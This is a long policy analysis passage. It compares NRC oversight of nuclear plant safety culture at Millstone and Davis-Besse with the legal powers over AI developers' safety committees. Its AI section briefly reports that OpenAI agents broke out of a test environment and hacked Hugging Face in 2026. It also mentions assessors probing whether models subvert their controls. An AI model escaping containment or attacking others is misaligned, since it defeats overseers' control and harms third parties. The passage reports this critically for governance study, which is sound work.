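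A backlog can also shrink because discouraged staff report fewer problems. Suppose a plant has 1,000 open repairs, and each month staff report 300 problems and fix 300. If managers hire more people and the plant fixes 350 a month, the backlog falls to 400 in a year. It also falls to 400 if staff report only 250 problems a month and the plant still fixes 300. An inspector therefore needs to know the number of new reports as well as the size of the backlog.

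Regulators also want staff to find problems before inspectors do, but the share that staff find depends on how hard inspectors look. If staff find 80 problems and inspectors find 20, the staff's share is 80%. If inspection hours then fall by 38%, as the NRC plans for routine inspection, and inspectors find proportionally fewer problems, the staff's share rises to about 87% without any change at the plant.

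In October 2003 NRC officials discussed other possible indicators of safety culture, including the number of temporary modifications at a plant and the error rates of individual programmes, according to *Nuclear Regulation* (2004). The report is by GAO, now called the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress.

The most direct evidence that management has improved is a decision by managers to give up production for safety when no rule or inspector required it. An inspector can ask for records of the last few times a safety concern delayed a restart or reduced power, then check who raised the concern, what the delay cost and how long managers took to agree. There may be only two or three such cases a year, and managers will offer the flattering ones, so the inspector should also use the operating logs to pick occasions when the plant kept running with a known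 fault.

Outside assessments add to this evidence if they ask the same questions in the same departments each time. A single good result soon after a restart may only mean that people are relieved to be back at work. The NRC has combined these kinds of evidence in different ways, most fully at Millstone and Davis-Besse.

### Millstone, 1996–1999

The Millstone nuclear plant in Connecticut then had three reactors. The licence for unit 1 prohibited staff from moving used fuel into the storage pool within 150 hours of shutdown, because the fuel needed time to cool. Staff often started sooner. They also routinely moved the whole core, although the safety studies assumed they would move only part of it. This produced more heat than the pool's cooling system was designed to handle. By early 1996 all three reactors had shut down.

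Investigations by the owner, an independent contractor and the NRC all found that workers had kept quiet about problems because they feared retaliation. The company's records were unreliable too. In 1996 a special NRC inspection team found that managers had closed corrective actions before anyone had completed them. GAO included this in a May 1997 report on problem plants, which Lochbaum (2013) reproduced in *Cumulative Effects of Regulation*.

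The NRC therefore couldn't rely on the company's word that it had fixed its equipment or that its staff were free to speak. It issued two orders in 1996. One required an independent contractor to verify the company's corrections before restart by examining a sample of safety systems in depth. The other required an independent firm to oversee how the company handled employees' concerns, and Little Harbor Consultants took on that work.

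The company set four goals for its working environment: employees would be willing to raise concerns, line managers would resolve them, the employee concerns programme would work, and managers would recognise and deal with retaliation. These are better criteria than completed training because an overseer can test each one against individual cases.

In 1997, 11% of the workforce told Little Harbor that they knew colleagues who would not take a concern to the programme. The share who were afraid to do so could be smaller, since several people may have had the same colleague in mind. An overseer can still use the answers to decide which departments to visit, and people may answer more frankly about colleagues than about themselves.

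The NRC let unit 3 restart in 1998. In 1999 it let unit 2 restart and ended the oversight of employee concerns. Unit 1 never restarted. The NRC also fined the owner $2.1 million, then a record, but lost revenue and repair costs did far more damage and nearly bankrupted the company.

Lochbaum judged that the NRC's interventions at Millstone and other plants had lasting success, although he worked for the Union of Concerned Scientists, which often criticises the NRC. He attributed later problems at Millstone to causes such as poor maintenance and deficient procedures, not a poor safety culture. This distinction is doubtful, since a poor safety culture can cause poor maintenance, as it did at Davis-Besse.

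### Davis-Besse, 2002–2004

Workers at Davis-Besse raised problems, but the company left those problems uncorrected for long periods. A 2003 NRC document quoted by Lochbaum contrasts the plant with Millstone on this point. Independent oversight of employee concerns would have helped little at Davis-Besse, because only 7% of its workers said in a 2003 survey that they feared retaliation.

The reactor's cooling water contains boric acid, which can corrode steel. From the late 1990s, the water leaked through cracks in nozzles, the tubes that pass through the reactor vessel's lid. Workers had to clean acid deposits from the building's air coolers 28 times between late 1998 and May 2001. The acid also clogged radiation monitors hundreds of times. FirstEnergy, the plant's owner, made cleaning the coolers a routine maintenance task instead of finding the leak.

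In spring 2000, FirstEnergy shut the reactor down to refuel it. The restart schedule didn't leave workers enough time to remove all the acid from the lid, but work orders and later company reports recorded the cleaning as done. For more than a decade, mainly because of the cost, the company had also put off a modification that would have made the lid easier to inspect.

Workers found the cavity in March 2002. At its deepest point, only a stainless steel lining less than a third of an inch thick held back the reactor's water, and the lining had begun to bulge and crack. The NRC later estimated, with considerable uncertainty, that the reactor could have run for another 2 to 13 months before the lid failed.

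That August, FirstEnergy's own analysis found that managers had focused on production and done the minimum needed to satisfy regulators, and so had come to accept equipment in poor condition. The NRC lists seven company reports on the causes, including one on the failure of quality assurance to prevent the damage and another evaluating the Company Nuclear Safety Review Board, an internal safety committee.

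These reviewers should have provided a check on line managers, but the corrosion went undetected for at least four years. Anyone who relied on the work orders would have thought the lid was clean, and the measured leak was within the legal limit. But the company had photographs from the 2000 outage that showed rust-coloured acid on the lid. A committee that had asked for photographs as well as completed work orders could have seen that the work orders were wrong.

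### Permission to restart

FirstEnergy agreed within a week of the discovery that it would not restart the reactor without the NRC's approval. The NRC set up a restart panel of officials from its headquarters, its regional office and the plant. The panel's checklist covered the new vessel lid and other safety equipment, the programmes that should have caught the corrosion, and the readiness of the plant and its staff. The panel also held public meetings near the plant, and by February 2004 the NRC had held more than 70.

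On safety culture, the NRC examined whether FirstEnergy had found the right causes and taken suitable corrective action, and whether that action was working. According to the final order in the Federal Register (2004), the NRC accepted the company's analysis of the management causes only after FirstEnergy had added studies of operations, engineering, oversight and corporate support.

GAO describes the NRC's third test both as assessing whether the corrections were effective and as checking whether the company had a process for monitoring their effectiveness. The second version is much easier to pass, because a company can have a sound monitoring process even if the corrections aren't working.

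FirstEnergy also had to show that its staff could run the plant. In September 2003 it tested the reactor's systems at normal operating pressure and found operational problems. NRC inspectors later reviewed how the company had evaluated and corrected them. This was better evidence than a training record because the inspectors could look at how staff had responded to real faults.

In November 2003, about 17% of workers in a company survey still thought managers cared more about cost and schedule than about safety and quality. The next month, the NRC noted significant improvements in safety culture but doubted they would last. It still had concerns in February 2004, and safety culture was one of the last issues it resolved before restart.

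On March 8, 2004, the NRC lifted the restriction and issued a confirmatory order (NRC, 2004). The order required FirstEnergy to commission independent assessments of operations, engineering, corrective action and safety culture every year for five years, and to inspect key reactor components during a shutdown between refuellings.

This was a sensible way to handle the remaining doubt. Waiting until nobody at the plant distrusted management could have kept it closed indefinitely, and the NRC couldn't see how managers would act under production pressure while the reactor was shut down. The NRC had also examined the safety culture thoroughly before it approved the restart, which it had not done at NIST. But GAO doesn't report a threshold for the survey result, so it is unclear whether 25% would have kept the plant closed.

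The plant shut down again one day after restarting because of faulty valves. Public Citizen's *Davis-Besse Nuclear Plant Shutdown*, a statement by a consumer advocacy group, points out that the valves weren't on the NRC's list of problems and had probably been faulty before the 2002 shutdown. This is a fair criticism of the testing, but good managers should shut a plant down when it has a fault.

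In the years that followed, the outside assessors gave the NRC something specific to follow up. *Confirmatory Order Independent Assessment*, from FirstEnergy's nuclear subsidiary FENOC, covers an engineering review in October 2004. In response, the company committed, among other things, to consider by March 31, 2005 whether to change its self-assessment procedure. Meeting that deadline would show only that the company had considered the changes. The benefit came from having assessors return the next year and look at the work again.

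The NRC reviewed 20 of these assessments and checked the assessors' credentials. It also ran its own inspections, paying particular attention to new signs of weakness in safety culture. In September 2009 it concluded that the company had met the order's conditions, according to Nuclear Engineering International.

In 2005 the NRC fined FirstEnergy $5.45 million, which in 2017 was still the largest penalty the NRC had imposed. The fine was less than 1% of the roughly $640 million that the shutdown and preparations for restart cost the company. FirstEnergy also paid $28 million in a settlement with the Justice Department, in which it accepted that prosecutors could prove its employees had knowingly made false statements to the NRC.

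### What the NRC missed

The NRC had already made the mistake of treating planned improvements as completed ones. In 1999 it cited FirstEnergy because boric acid had corroded bolts on a valve, and the company promised to improve its corrosion programme. Inspectors found the completed and planned improvements adequate, but never checked the planned ones afterwards because they assumed the company had carried them out. In 2000 the NRC also dropped its rarely used procedure for inspecting corrosion programmes.

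Inspectors were also too easily satisfied about the leak. FirstEnergy repaired a valve in 1999, and the NRC called its efforts to reduce leakage effective in a report. But the unexplained leakage afterwards was 0.15 to 0.25 gallons a minute, roughly 2.5 to 4 times its earlier level. The NRC didn't pursue the difference because the limit was 1 gallon a minute. FirstEnergy later estimated that the leak responsible for the cavity was about 0.025 gallons a minute.

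GAO found that the NRC scrutinised Davis-Besse less because it considered FirstEnergy a good performer. Regional managers spent less time on the plant at their assessment meetings. From 2000 the plant also received only Green results. Under the oversight process that began that year, inspectors could report only issues that were more than minor, and the signs of leakage disappeared from their reports. The NRC's higher threshold of 2026 carries the same risk.

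Staff shortages also contributed. The NRC had no senior project engineer for Davis-Besse for most of the year beginning in June 1997, and again from September 1999 to May 2000. But GAO doubted that filling vacancies would have been enough. The resident inspectors had seen the signs but didn't know what they meant, and their information never reached a specialist who might have understood it.

The NRC then wrote its own list of lessons. By March 2004 it had carried out 21 of 51 recommendations, but it had not committed to checking whether the changes worked. GAO also wanted the agency to find a way to spot early signs of declining safety at plants. The NRC objected that this would mean managing licensees, and GAO replied that the agency could analyse changes in performance without telling managers how to run a plant.

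This disagreement dated back to at least 1997, when GAO found in a report that the NRC had let problems persist at Millstone and two other plants partly because it relied on licensees' promises. GAO also found that the NRC had no process for making sure that licensees employed competent managers.

### The dispute over the delayed shutdown

The most serious accusation concerned the last months before workers found the cavity. In August 2001 the NRC asked the operators of reactors with a high risk of cracked nozzles to inspect them by December 31 or justify a delay. FirstEnergy wanted to wait until its refuelling shutdown at the end of March. NRC staff drafted an order to shut the plant, but at the end of November the agency agreed to let it run until February 16.

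The NRC's inspector general reported in December 2002 that the agency had made this decision largely to reduce the financial impact on FirstEnergy. He also found that the agency seemed to require absolute proof of a safety problem before shutting down a plant.

The Commission rejected both findings. In *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse*, its chairman, Meserve (2003), replied that the expert staff had unanimously agreed that no significant safety concern ruled out the short delay. The cracks workers later found were within the range the staff had predicted, and nobody at the NRC had known about the cavity. He accepted only that the staff should have documented their reasons sooner and made sure they understood the company's temporary safety measures.

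Meserve was right that the cavity can't show what officials believed in November 2001, but the NRC's own figures were troubling even without it. The staff estimated that nozzle cracking raised the chance of core damage by about 5.4 in 100,000 a year. The agency's guidance for licence changes generally ruled out an increase of 1 in 100,000 or more. Officials told GAO they had accepted the risk because it would last only seven weeks.

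GAO found nothing in the NRC's records to support or refute the claim that money influenced the decision to let FirstEnergy keep operating. The NRC hadn't documented the meeting at which it made the decision, and it took a year to send FirstEnergy its reasons. A regulator that lets a company keep operating should write down its reasons at the time, partly to protect itself from this kind of accusation.

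Deciding how much proof to require is harder. The NRC thought it needed proof of a leak before it could shut the plant for breaking the rule against leaks, but it could get that proof only by shutting the plant. A regulator that wants proof of bad management before it acts can face the same problem.

### Staff, independence and dissent

A regulator needs people who can recognise a warning sign and remember what happened at other plants. In 1999, the NRC closed an office of about 33 people who studied operating experience, to save resources. GAO noted that even this office hadn't flagged boric acid as a major concern, so having a specialist unit doesn't guarantee that a regulator will recognise warning signs.

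In June 2025 a group that included five former NRC commissioners discussed the agency's culture for the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, which promotes new nuclear power. *Improving Nuclear Regulatory Commission Organizational Culture* (Lutz and Cole, 2025) reports that participants worried about a "brain drain", which they blamed on inflexible pay, slow hiring and limited careers for technical experts. The NRC ranked first among comparable federal agencies as a place to work from 2007 to 2010, but 23rd out of 26 in 2023.

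A May 2025 executive order required the NRC to reorganise and reduce its staff, but allowed growth in areas such as new reactor licensing. The NRC cites advances in technology as one reason for cutting inspection hours. Better technology may justify fewer routine checks, but judging whether managers have changed takes experienced people and doesn't get much quicker as equipment improves.

The regulator also needs to be able to keep a plant closed when closure is expensive. In June 2025 the president dismissed Christopher Hanson, an NRC commissioner. Other commissioners now know that they could lose their posts too, though the dismissal isn't evidence that anyone has pressed the agency to release a particular plant.

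Inspectors who think their own agency is about to close a case too soon need a way to object. The NRC expects staff to discuss disagreements with their supervisors first. If that fails, its Differing Views Program lets them use the nonconcurrence process while the agency is still considering a decision, or file a differing professional opinion once it has taken a position.

NRC staff have had doubts about these routes for raising concerns. In surveys that Lochbaum cites, only 15% of staff in 2009 and 2012 said they would be willing to raise a concern through a differing professional opinion, and 16% to 18% thought that using the process would harm their careers. The NRC would look further into a plant whose staff gave similar answers.

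On March 6, 2026, the NRC revised the programme. Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026) gives the new targets.

| Process | Earlier time in business days | New target in business days |
|---|---|---|
| Nonconcurrence | 59 | 11 to 15 |
| Differing professional opinion | 135, a goal the NRC did not always meet | 11 to 21 |

NRC staff now use a screening tool to rank each objection by safety significance, and spend more effort on the higher-ranked ones. They also check whether the agency has already dealt with the issue. The people who handle an objection work on nothing else until they finish. In two trials of the nonconcurrence process, they took an average of 7.5 business days.

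Mike King, the NRC's executive director for operations, said the old process was slow and many of the issues had little safety significance. He also said the changes would not make reviews less thorough. Congress had told the agency in the ADVANCE Act to let objections affect its decisions and schedules only in proportion to their safety significance. The former officials also wanted faster decisions. But staff raise only about ten formal objections a year, so the changes save little time overall.

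Davis-Besse is a good argument for fast reviews. Suppose an NRC engineer had formally objected on November 29, 2001, while the agency was still considering the delay. A 59-business-day review would have ended in late February 2002, after the reactor had shut down, while a 15-business-day review would have ended before Christmas, in time to affect whether the plant ran past December 31.

It also shows the danger of the screening tool. NRC officials didn't think the rust and acid were significant, so an objection based on them would probably have received a low ranking and a quick review. The NRC could reduce this risk by having a specialist from outside the responsible office review low rankings, and by checking a few years later whether any of the low-ranked objections proved right.

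## Safety committees at AI developers and the authorities that can examine them

FirstEnergy could not restart Davis-Besse until the NRC agreed, which gave the NRC time to ask whether the plant's managers had changed. Developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, need no regulator's permission to train or release a model. In published safety frameworks, they set out which risks they test for and what they do when a model reaches a threshold. Since January 2026, California law has required the largest developers to publish such a framework and comply with it. An authority examining a developer's safety committee therefore mostly has to work with rules the developer wrote for itself.

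### OpenAI's two committees

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has one safety committee in its management and another on its board. The management committee, the Safety Advisory Group, consists of leaders from different parts of the company. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's main safety framework, the group recommends safeguards, and the chief executive or someone he designates approves or rejects the recommendations. The group therefore advises the people its members work for, as the plant committee does at Diablo Canyon.

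The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees these decisions. The Foundation is the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. OpenAI (2025) wrote in an update on its voluntary commitments that the committee can delay a major release until safety concerns are resolved. In late 2025 the committee had four members and was chaired by Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University.

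OpenAI changed its safety review process after its agents broke out of a test environment in July 2026 and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 18, 2026) describes three stages: research, deployment to employees, and external deployment. A model needs a safety review to move from one stage to the next. This improves on reviewing models only before release, because the attack happened during testing.

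OpenAI writes that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the board committee. OpenAI could make a decision that neither committee sees and still act consistently with that statement.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally this documentation would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power, though OpenAI calls that an aspiration. A safety committee that had such a document could at least challenge its argument before training continued.

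OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is the more important text for legal purposes. OpenAI (2026) published it on May 28 to explain how its practices align with California and EU requirements. Staff must document why a model's remaining risks are acceptable and the foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning might no longer hold. This record could be very useful to an inspector. But the framework doesn't require the Safety Advisory Group to vote or record dissent, and the group's recommendations inform the justification only "as available and appropriate".

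The governance framework also refers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework for details of who decides. OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Material updates to the governance framework go to the board committee, and OpenAI publishes them with reasons within 30 days. It is unclear whether a change to the appendix alone would count as a material update.

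Outsiders can struggle to establish even basic facts about the staff who support these committees. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, covers a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI says the team still exists. An inspector could probably settle the matter quickly by asking who now does the team's work and whom they report to.

### Anthropic's officer, board and trust

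Anthropic, the maker of Claude, relies more on two individuals: its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the company's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Under version 3.4 of the policy, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Company experts draft the report, and other staff look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for development and deployment.

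After they approve the report, they send it to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, along with their decisions and the internal feedback. The trust's members have no financial stake in Anthropic, and the trust can elect a majority of the company's directors. The board and the trust therefore normally learn of the decision after it is made.

They must approve the report in advance if Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on "marginal risk", the argument that its models add little to the risk that other developers' models already pose. A company that fears falling behind is especially likely to use this argument, so it makes sense to require approval when Anthropic relies on it. The policy doesn't specify who decides how heavily the case depends on the argument.

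Anthropic's arrangements for dissent are better than those in OpenAI's governance framework. The board and the trust receive the internal criticism as well as the finished report, and at least 200 employees see the unredacted version. Staff can report breaches of the policy anonymously to the officer or to an executive who doesn't report to the officer. If the allegation concerns the officer, at least one board member must be able to receive it. The board gets quarterly updates on all reports of breaches, including unsubstantiated ones.

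However, the officer has a worrying number of roles. The same person approves decisions about models, interprets the policy, oversees the resources for carrying it out and handles complaints that the company has broken it.

Anthropic must obtain an outside review of a Risk Report only if the report covers a "highly capable" model and its public version omits information that a reader would need to judge the conclusions. Anthropic's models meet the "highly capable" threshold if they could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI has contributed to a doubling of the pace of AI progress. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* calls this threshold a very high bar.

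The trust can also request a review at other times, and it must approve the reviewers. Anthropic added both powers in April 2026. Reviewers may publish their criticism, subject to confidentiality, and Anthropic asks for it within 30 days.

About once a year, another third party checks whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but not whether its decisions were sound. Similarly, an NRC inspector who confirms that a research reactor's committee had a quorum learns that it followed a procedural rule, but not whether it made good decisions.

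The policy is voluntary, and Anthropic deals with legal requirements such as California's in separate documents. An authority may therefore be unable to enforce the policy's most useful promises about governance. The board can change the policy after consulting the trust. Anthropic issued five versions between February and July 2026, so an inspector would first have to establish which one applied on the day of a decision.

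### Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and xAI

In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind named three bodies that might review and approve its response when a model reached an alert threshold: its AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust and Safety Compliance Council. The power to approve a response is stronger than an advisory role, but the framework did not specify which council had to act or set rules for voting or recording disagreement.

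Under Microsoft's framework from the same month, staff made a recommendation and the executives in charge of AI governance, or their delegates, made the final decision. Meta's framework also left the decision to senior leaders. In August 2025 xAI described individual "risk owners" instead of a committee. These arrangements can work if the executives are careful, but they include no independent member who could object.

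| Developer | Who reviews | Who decides | Who else can block | What happens to dissent | What outsiders see |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders | Chief executive or designee | Board's Safety and Security Committee | Governance framework requires no vote or record of dissent | Model reports; framework changes with reasons |
| Anthropic | Internal experts, then other staff | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Board and trust, if the case depends on marginal risk | Internal feedback goes to the board and trust | Redacted Risk Reports; some outside reviews |
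| Google DeepMind (February 2025) | One or more of three councils | The same councils | No outside body | No published rule | The framework and reports on models |

### The European Union's powers

The European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since August 2, 2026. Developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce "systemic" risks and report serious incidents. The Act contains little about committees, but its code of practice, published in July 2025, covers them at length.

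Under the code's safety chapter, a company must assign responsibility for overseeing systemic risk, for example to a board committee. It must also assign someone to assure the board that the company's risk management works. The chapter also asks for a "healthy risk culture". Its examples of evidence include staff being able to challenge decisions, reporting channels that people use, and anonymous surveys showing that staff are comfortable raising concerns. These examples resemble the traits the NRC agreed with the nuclear industry. The surveys need the same caution as the one NIST ran after its accident.

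Companies can choose whether to sign the code. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. A company that doesn't sign must show the Commission in some other way that it complies with the Act.

The Commission can demand documents and any other information it needs to assess compliance, which could include a safety committee's minutes if they bear on how the company judged a risk. It can fine a company that gives false answers. It can also test the model, order the company to reduce a risk, and restrict or withdraw the model from the EU market. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

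The EU AI Act gives the Commission the strongest powers anyone holds over frontier developers, but they are designed mainly for examining models. The Act's chapter on general-purpose models doesn't let officials enter an office or attend a committee meeting. The Commission may also examine the wrong committee, because OpenAI assigns oversight for EU purposes to the directors of its Irish subsidiary, and its governance framework doesn't give them any stated power to stop a training run in California.

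### State laws

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, applies its main duties to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with a very large amount of computing power. They must publish a framework that covers, among other things, the internal governance practices they use to make sure staff follow it. They must also:

- review the framework every year;
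- report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days;
- send the office regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally;
- give staff an anonymous way to report dangers, and update directors on the reports every quarter.

The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. A company with $40 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million about every 13 minutes. A public finding that the company ignored its own safety committee would hurt it more than the fine.

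California's law requires a developer's framework to describe governance but sets no minimum requirements for membership, independence or dissent. The law also gives developers a reason to promise little. A company that commits its committee to reviewing every model breaks the law if the committee misses one, but if the company writes only that the committee "may" review models, the attorney general has almost nothing to enforce. ONR avoids this problem at UK nuclear sites by writing the committee's duties itself and approving its terms of reference.

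The attorney general may learn more from whistleblowers, whom the law protects, than from the published frameworks. A developer may not retaliate against staff responsible for assessing critical safety risks who report a serious danger to the attorney general. A committee member who saw managers suppress an objection and reported it might be protected, but only if the danger was severe enough.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It also requires developers to publish a framework, and it gives them 72 hours to report safety incidents. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which also supervises banks, will oversee the largest developers and publish annual reports. Depending on the rules it writes, the office could become the first in the US with staff who follow developers'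 governance year after year.

Illinois' SB 315 provides for outside audits from 2028. An auditor who returned each year could notice that a committee had stopped objecting, which is difficult to see from incident reports. But auditors who only compare a company's conduct with its own framework will be limited where the framework is vague.

California legislators have also proposed ways to organise private checks on AI. As introduced in 2025, SB 813 would have let the attorney general designate private bodies to certify developers and given certified developers some protection in lawsuits, while AB 1405 would have created a state register of AI auditors. Neither text would have set up a public inspectorate.

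### The terms for OpenAI's restructuring

The most specific legal control over an AI developer's safety committee came from the law on charities. OpenAI needed the attorneys general of California and Delaware not to oppose its October 2025 restructuring, because the nonprofit's assets have to serve its charitable purpose. Both set conditions for the Safety and Security Committee:

- The committee stays with the nonprofit and oversees safety across the company.
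- It can require safeguards, and can halt a release even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it.
- Its chair may not sit on the company's board, but can observe that board's meetings.
- On safety and security questions, the company's directors must put the mission ahead of shareholders' financial interests.

OpenAI must also give the attorneys general advance notice of significant governance changes. These terms are closer to a licence condition than anything in the AI statutes, because an outside authority has set what the committee can do.

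However, the committee's independence is limited. At the time of the restructuring, every director of the nonprofit except Kolter also sat on the company's board. Unlike ONR, which routinely receives committee minutes from UK licensees, the attorneys general don't routinely receive this committee's minutes. They could therefore find it hard to tell whether the committee had considered halting a release and decided against it, or had never discussed it. The terms also apply only to OpenAI. Other developers didn't need the same consent, so the attorneys general had no similar opportunity to negotiate with them.

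### Lawsuits and investigations

Once an authority has grounds to investigate, it can learn much more about a company's management. On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, after serving an investigative subpoena in September. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that his office said OpenAI hadn't answered detailed questions about such incidents.

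Bonta called the attack "the predictable result of an internal culture" that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety, and said it was one of 80 known incidents, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. The NRC makes the same kind of inference when it groups separate findings into a theme about management, but it publishes its thresholds beforehand, while Bonta has to persuade a judge. OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out over a problem every major developer has identified, and that it has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards since July.

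A culture that favours growth isn't illegal in itself, so Bonta relies on California's laws on public nuisance and unfair competition. He wants the court to order changes in OpenAI's practices and make it give up profits from the ones he considers risky, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (Bonk, 2026) puts the civil penalty at $2,500 per violation. If each of the 80 incidents counted once, the total would be only $200,000, but a court could count violations differently, for example by the number of people a false statement misled.

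The court order matters more than the penalty because it could require specific monitoring and secure testing, and perhaps reporting to the board. Before a trial, the state can also demand internal documents and question witnesses under oath, probably including people who sat on the safety committees. The state would learn more about the committees this way than from any framework, but only after an attack, and the company's lawyers will contest much of what it seeks.

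Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June 2026. In Florida Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026), the state alleges that the company suppressed internal safety warnings about ChatGPT. If Florida proves this, it will have shown that internal review failed, as well as that the product was faulty. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) lists ten counts, including negligence and deceptive practices, and penalties of up to $10,000 per violation. Because Altman is a defendant, the suit also puts pressure on the person who can overrule OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group.

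The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed in September 2026 that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. It can demand documents and testimony, and act against unfair or deceptive business practices. If a developer falsely claimed that a safety committee reviews every model, that could count as a deceptive practice. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first breach of its general ban on deception, but it can seek penalties if the company later violates an FTC order.

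Such orders can change a company's committees. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion for violating an earlier privacy order, and the new order required an independent privacy committee on its board. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, also had to certify the company's compliance every quarter. The FTC could seek similar terms for a safety committee, but it would first need a case strong enough to make a developer settle or persuade a court to impose them.

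### The White House accord and the embedded assessors

On September 29, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and no authority can enforce it directly. A company that falsely claimed to follow it might still face a deception case.

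Earlier that month, Anthropic had pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. On November 16, the day California sued, OpenAI named four organisations for a first phase of assessments. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company linking them to its commitments under the accord.

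The assessors will mostly study models and safeguards. METR will examine alignment and monitoring on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own evaluations. Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert the controls on them. None of the four assignments covers whether the Safety Advisory Group challenges management.

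The assessors also have less access than an employee. OpenAI approves in advance which staff Apollo may talk to. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, it must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI responds that this kind of assessment has no standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

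Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI sets different terms for each assessor and has the final say on much of what they investigate. This is a strong objection to calling the programme an inspection, since NRC inspectors choose whom to interview. The work still has some value. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove information because it is confidential, but not simply because it is unfavourable. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something Apollo learnt from an employee, Apollo can publish the refusal. Readers would then know roughly where the evidence is incomplete, which is more than most voluntary reviews offer.

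The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested frontier models for three years, but it doesn't have an inspectorate's powers either. AISI says in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it isn't seeking to mandate requirements for developers.

### What the authorities can and can't do

The table covers powers that exist now or begin on January 1, 2027.

| Committee or role | Power that reaches it | Holder | Penalty |
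|---|---|---|---|
| Whoever oversees systemic risk at a developer active in the EU | Demand information; test the model; order risk reduction; restrict or withdraw the model | European Commission | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Committees and officers in a published California framework | Enforce compliance with the framework | California attorney general | Up to $1 million per violation |
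| The same, in a New York framework | Enforce the RAISE Act | New York attorney general, with a new office for oversight | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Hold OpenAI to the 2025 terms | California and Delaware attorneys general | No set fine; they could go to court |
| Any committee whose work bears on a case | Demand documents and testimony; seek a court order | State attorneys general | In the current suits, up to $2,500 per violation in California and $10,000 in Florida |
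| Any committee a developer makes claims about | Investigate deception; seek an order | FTC | Usually none for a first breach; fines for violating an order |
| Board committee under the White House accord | None | None | None |

Authorities can therefore set some requirements and punish some breaches. The Commission could request many of these committees' papers, and a state could obtain them in a lawsuit, but no authority has a routine programme for inspecting the committees.

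No authority has a published method for deciding when separate failures point to a management problem. Incident reports now go to several places, and AI developers mostly keep their internal records of smaller problems to themselves. California's claim about OpenAI's culture is so far an allegation.

Authorities also generally can't make a developer wait to train its next model until they are satisfied that its management has improved. The Commission could keep a model off the EU market, and a US court could impose conditions after the state won its case. But there is no equivalent of the NRC's restart panel. When OpenAI paused training in 2026, the company itself decided when it was safe to resume.

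Congress could create these powers. According to Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Democrats will hold at least 250 House seats and 56 Senate seats after the November 2026 elections. He thinks an AI bill could probably get the 60 Senate votes needed to overcome a filibuster, but overriding a presidential veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. He sees signs of much broader support for protecting whistleblowers at AI companies and for mandatory incident reporting to Congress. Both measures would help an inspector decide what to investigate, but Congress would still have to create the inspector's role.

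## How an inspection of an AI developer's safety committee could work

To inspect an AI developer's safety committee properly, an inspectorate would need the power to read the company's internal records, question its staff in private and stop particular kinds of work. No authority has all three powers over AI developers, so the procedure below is a proposal. Most of its steps come from nuclear regulation, adapted where AI development differs. The incidents of 2026 give an early indication of what an inspection might find.

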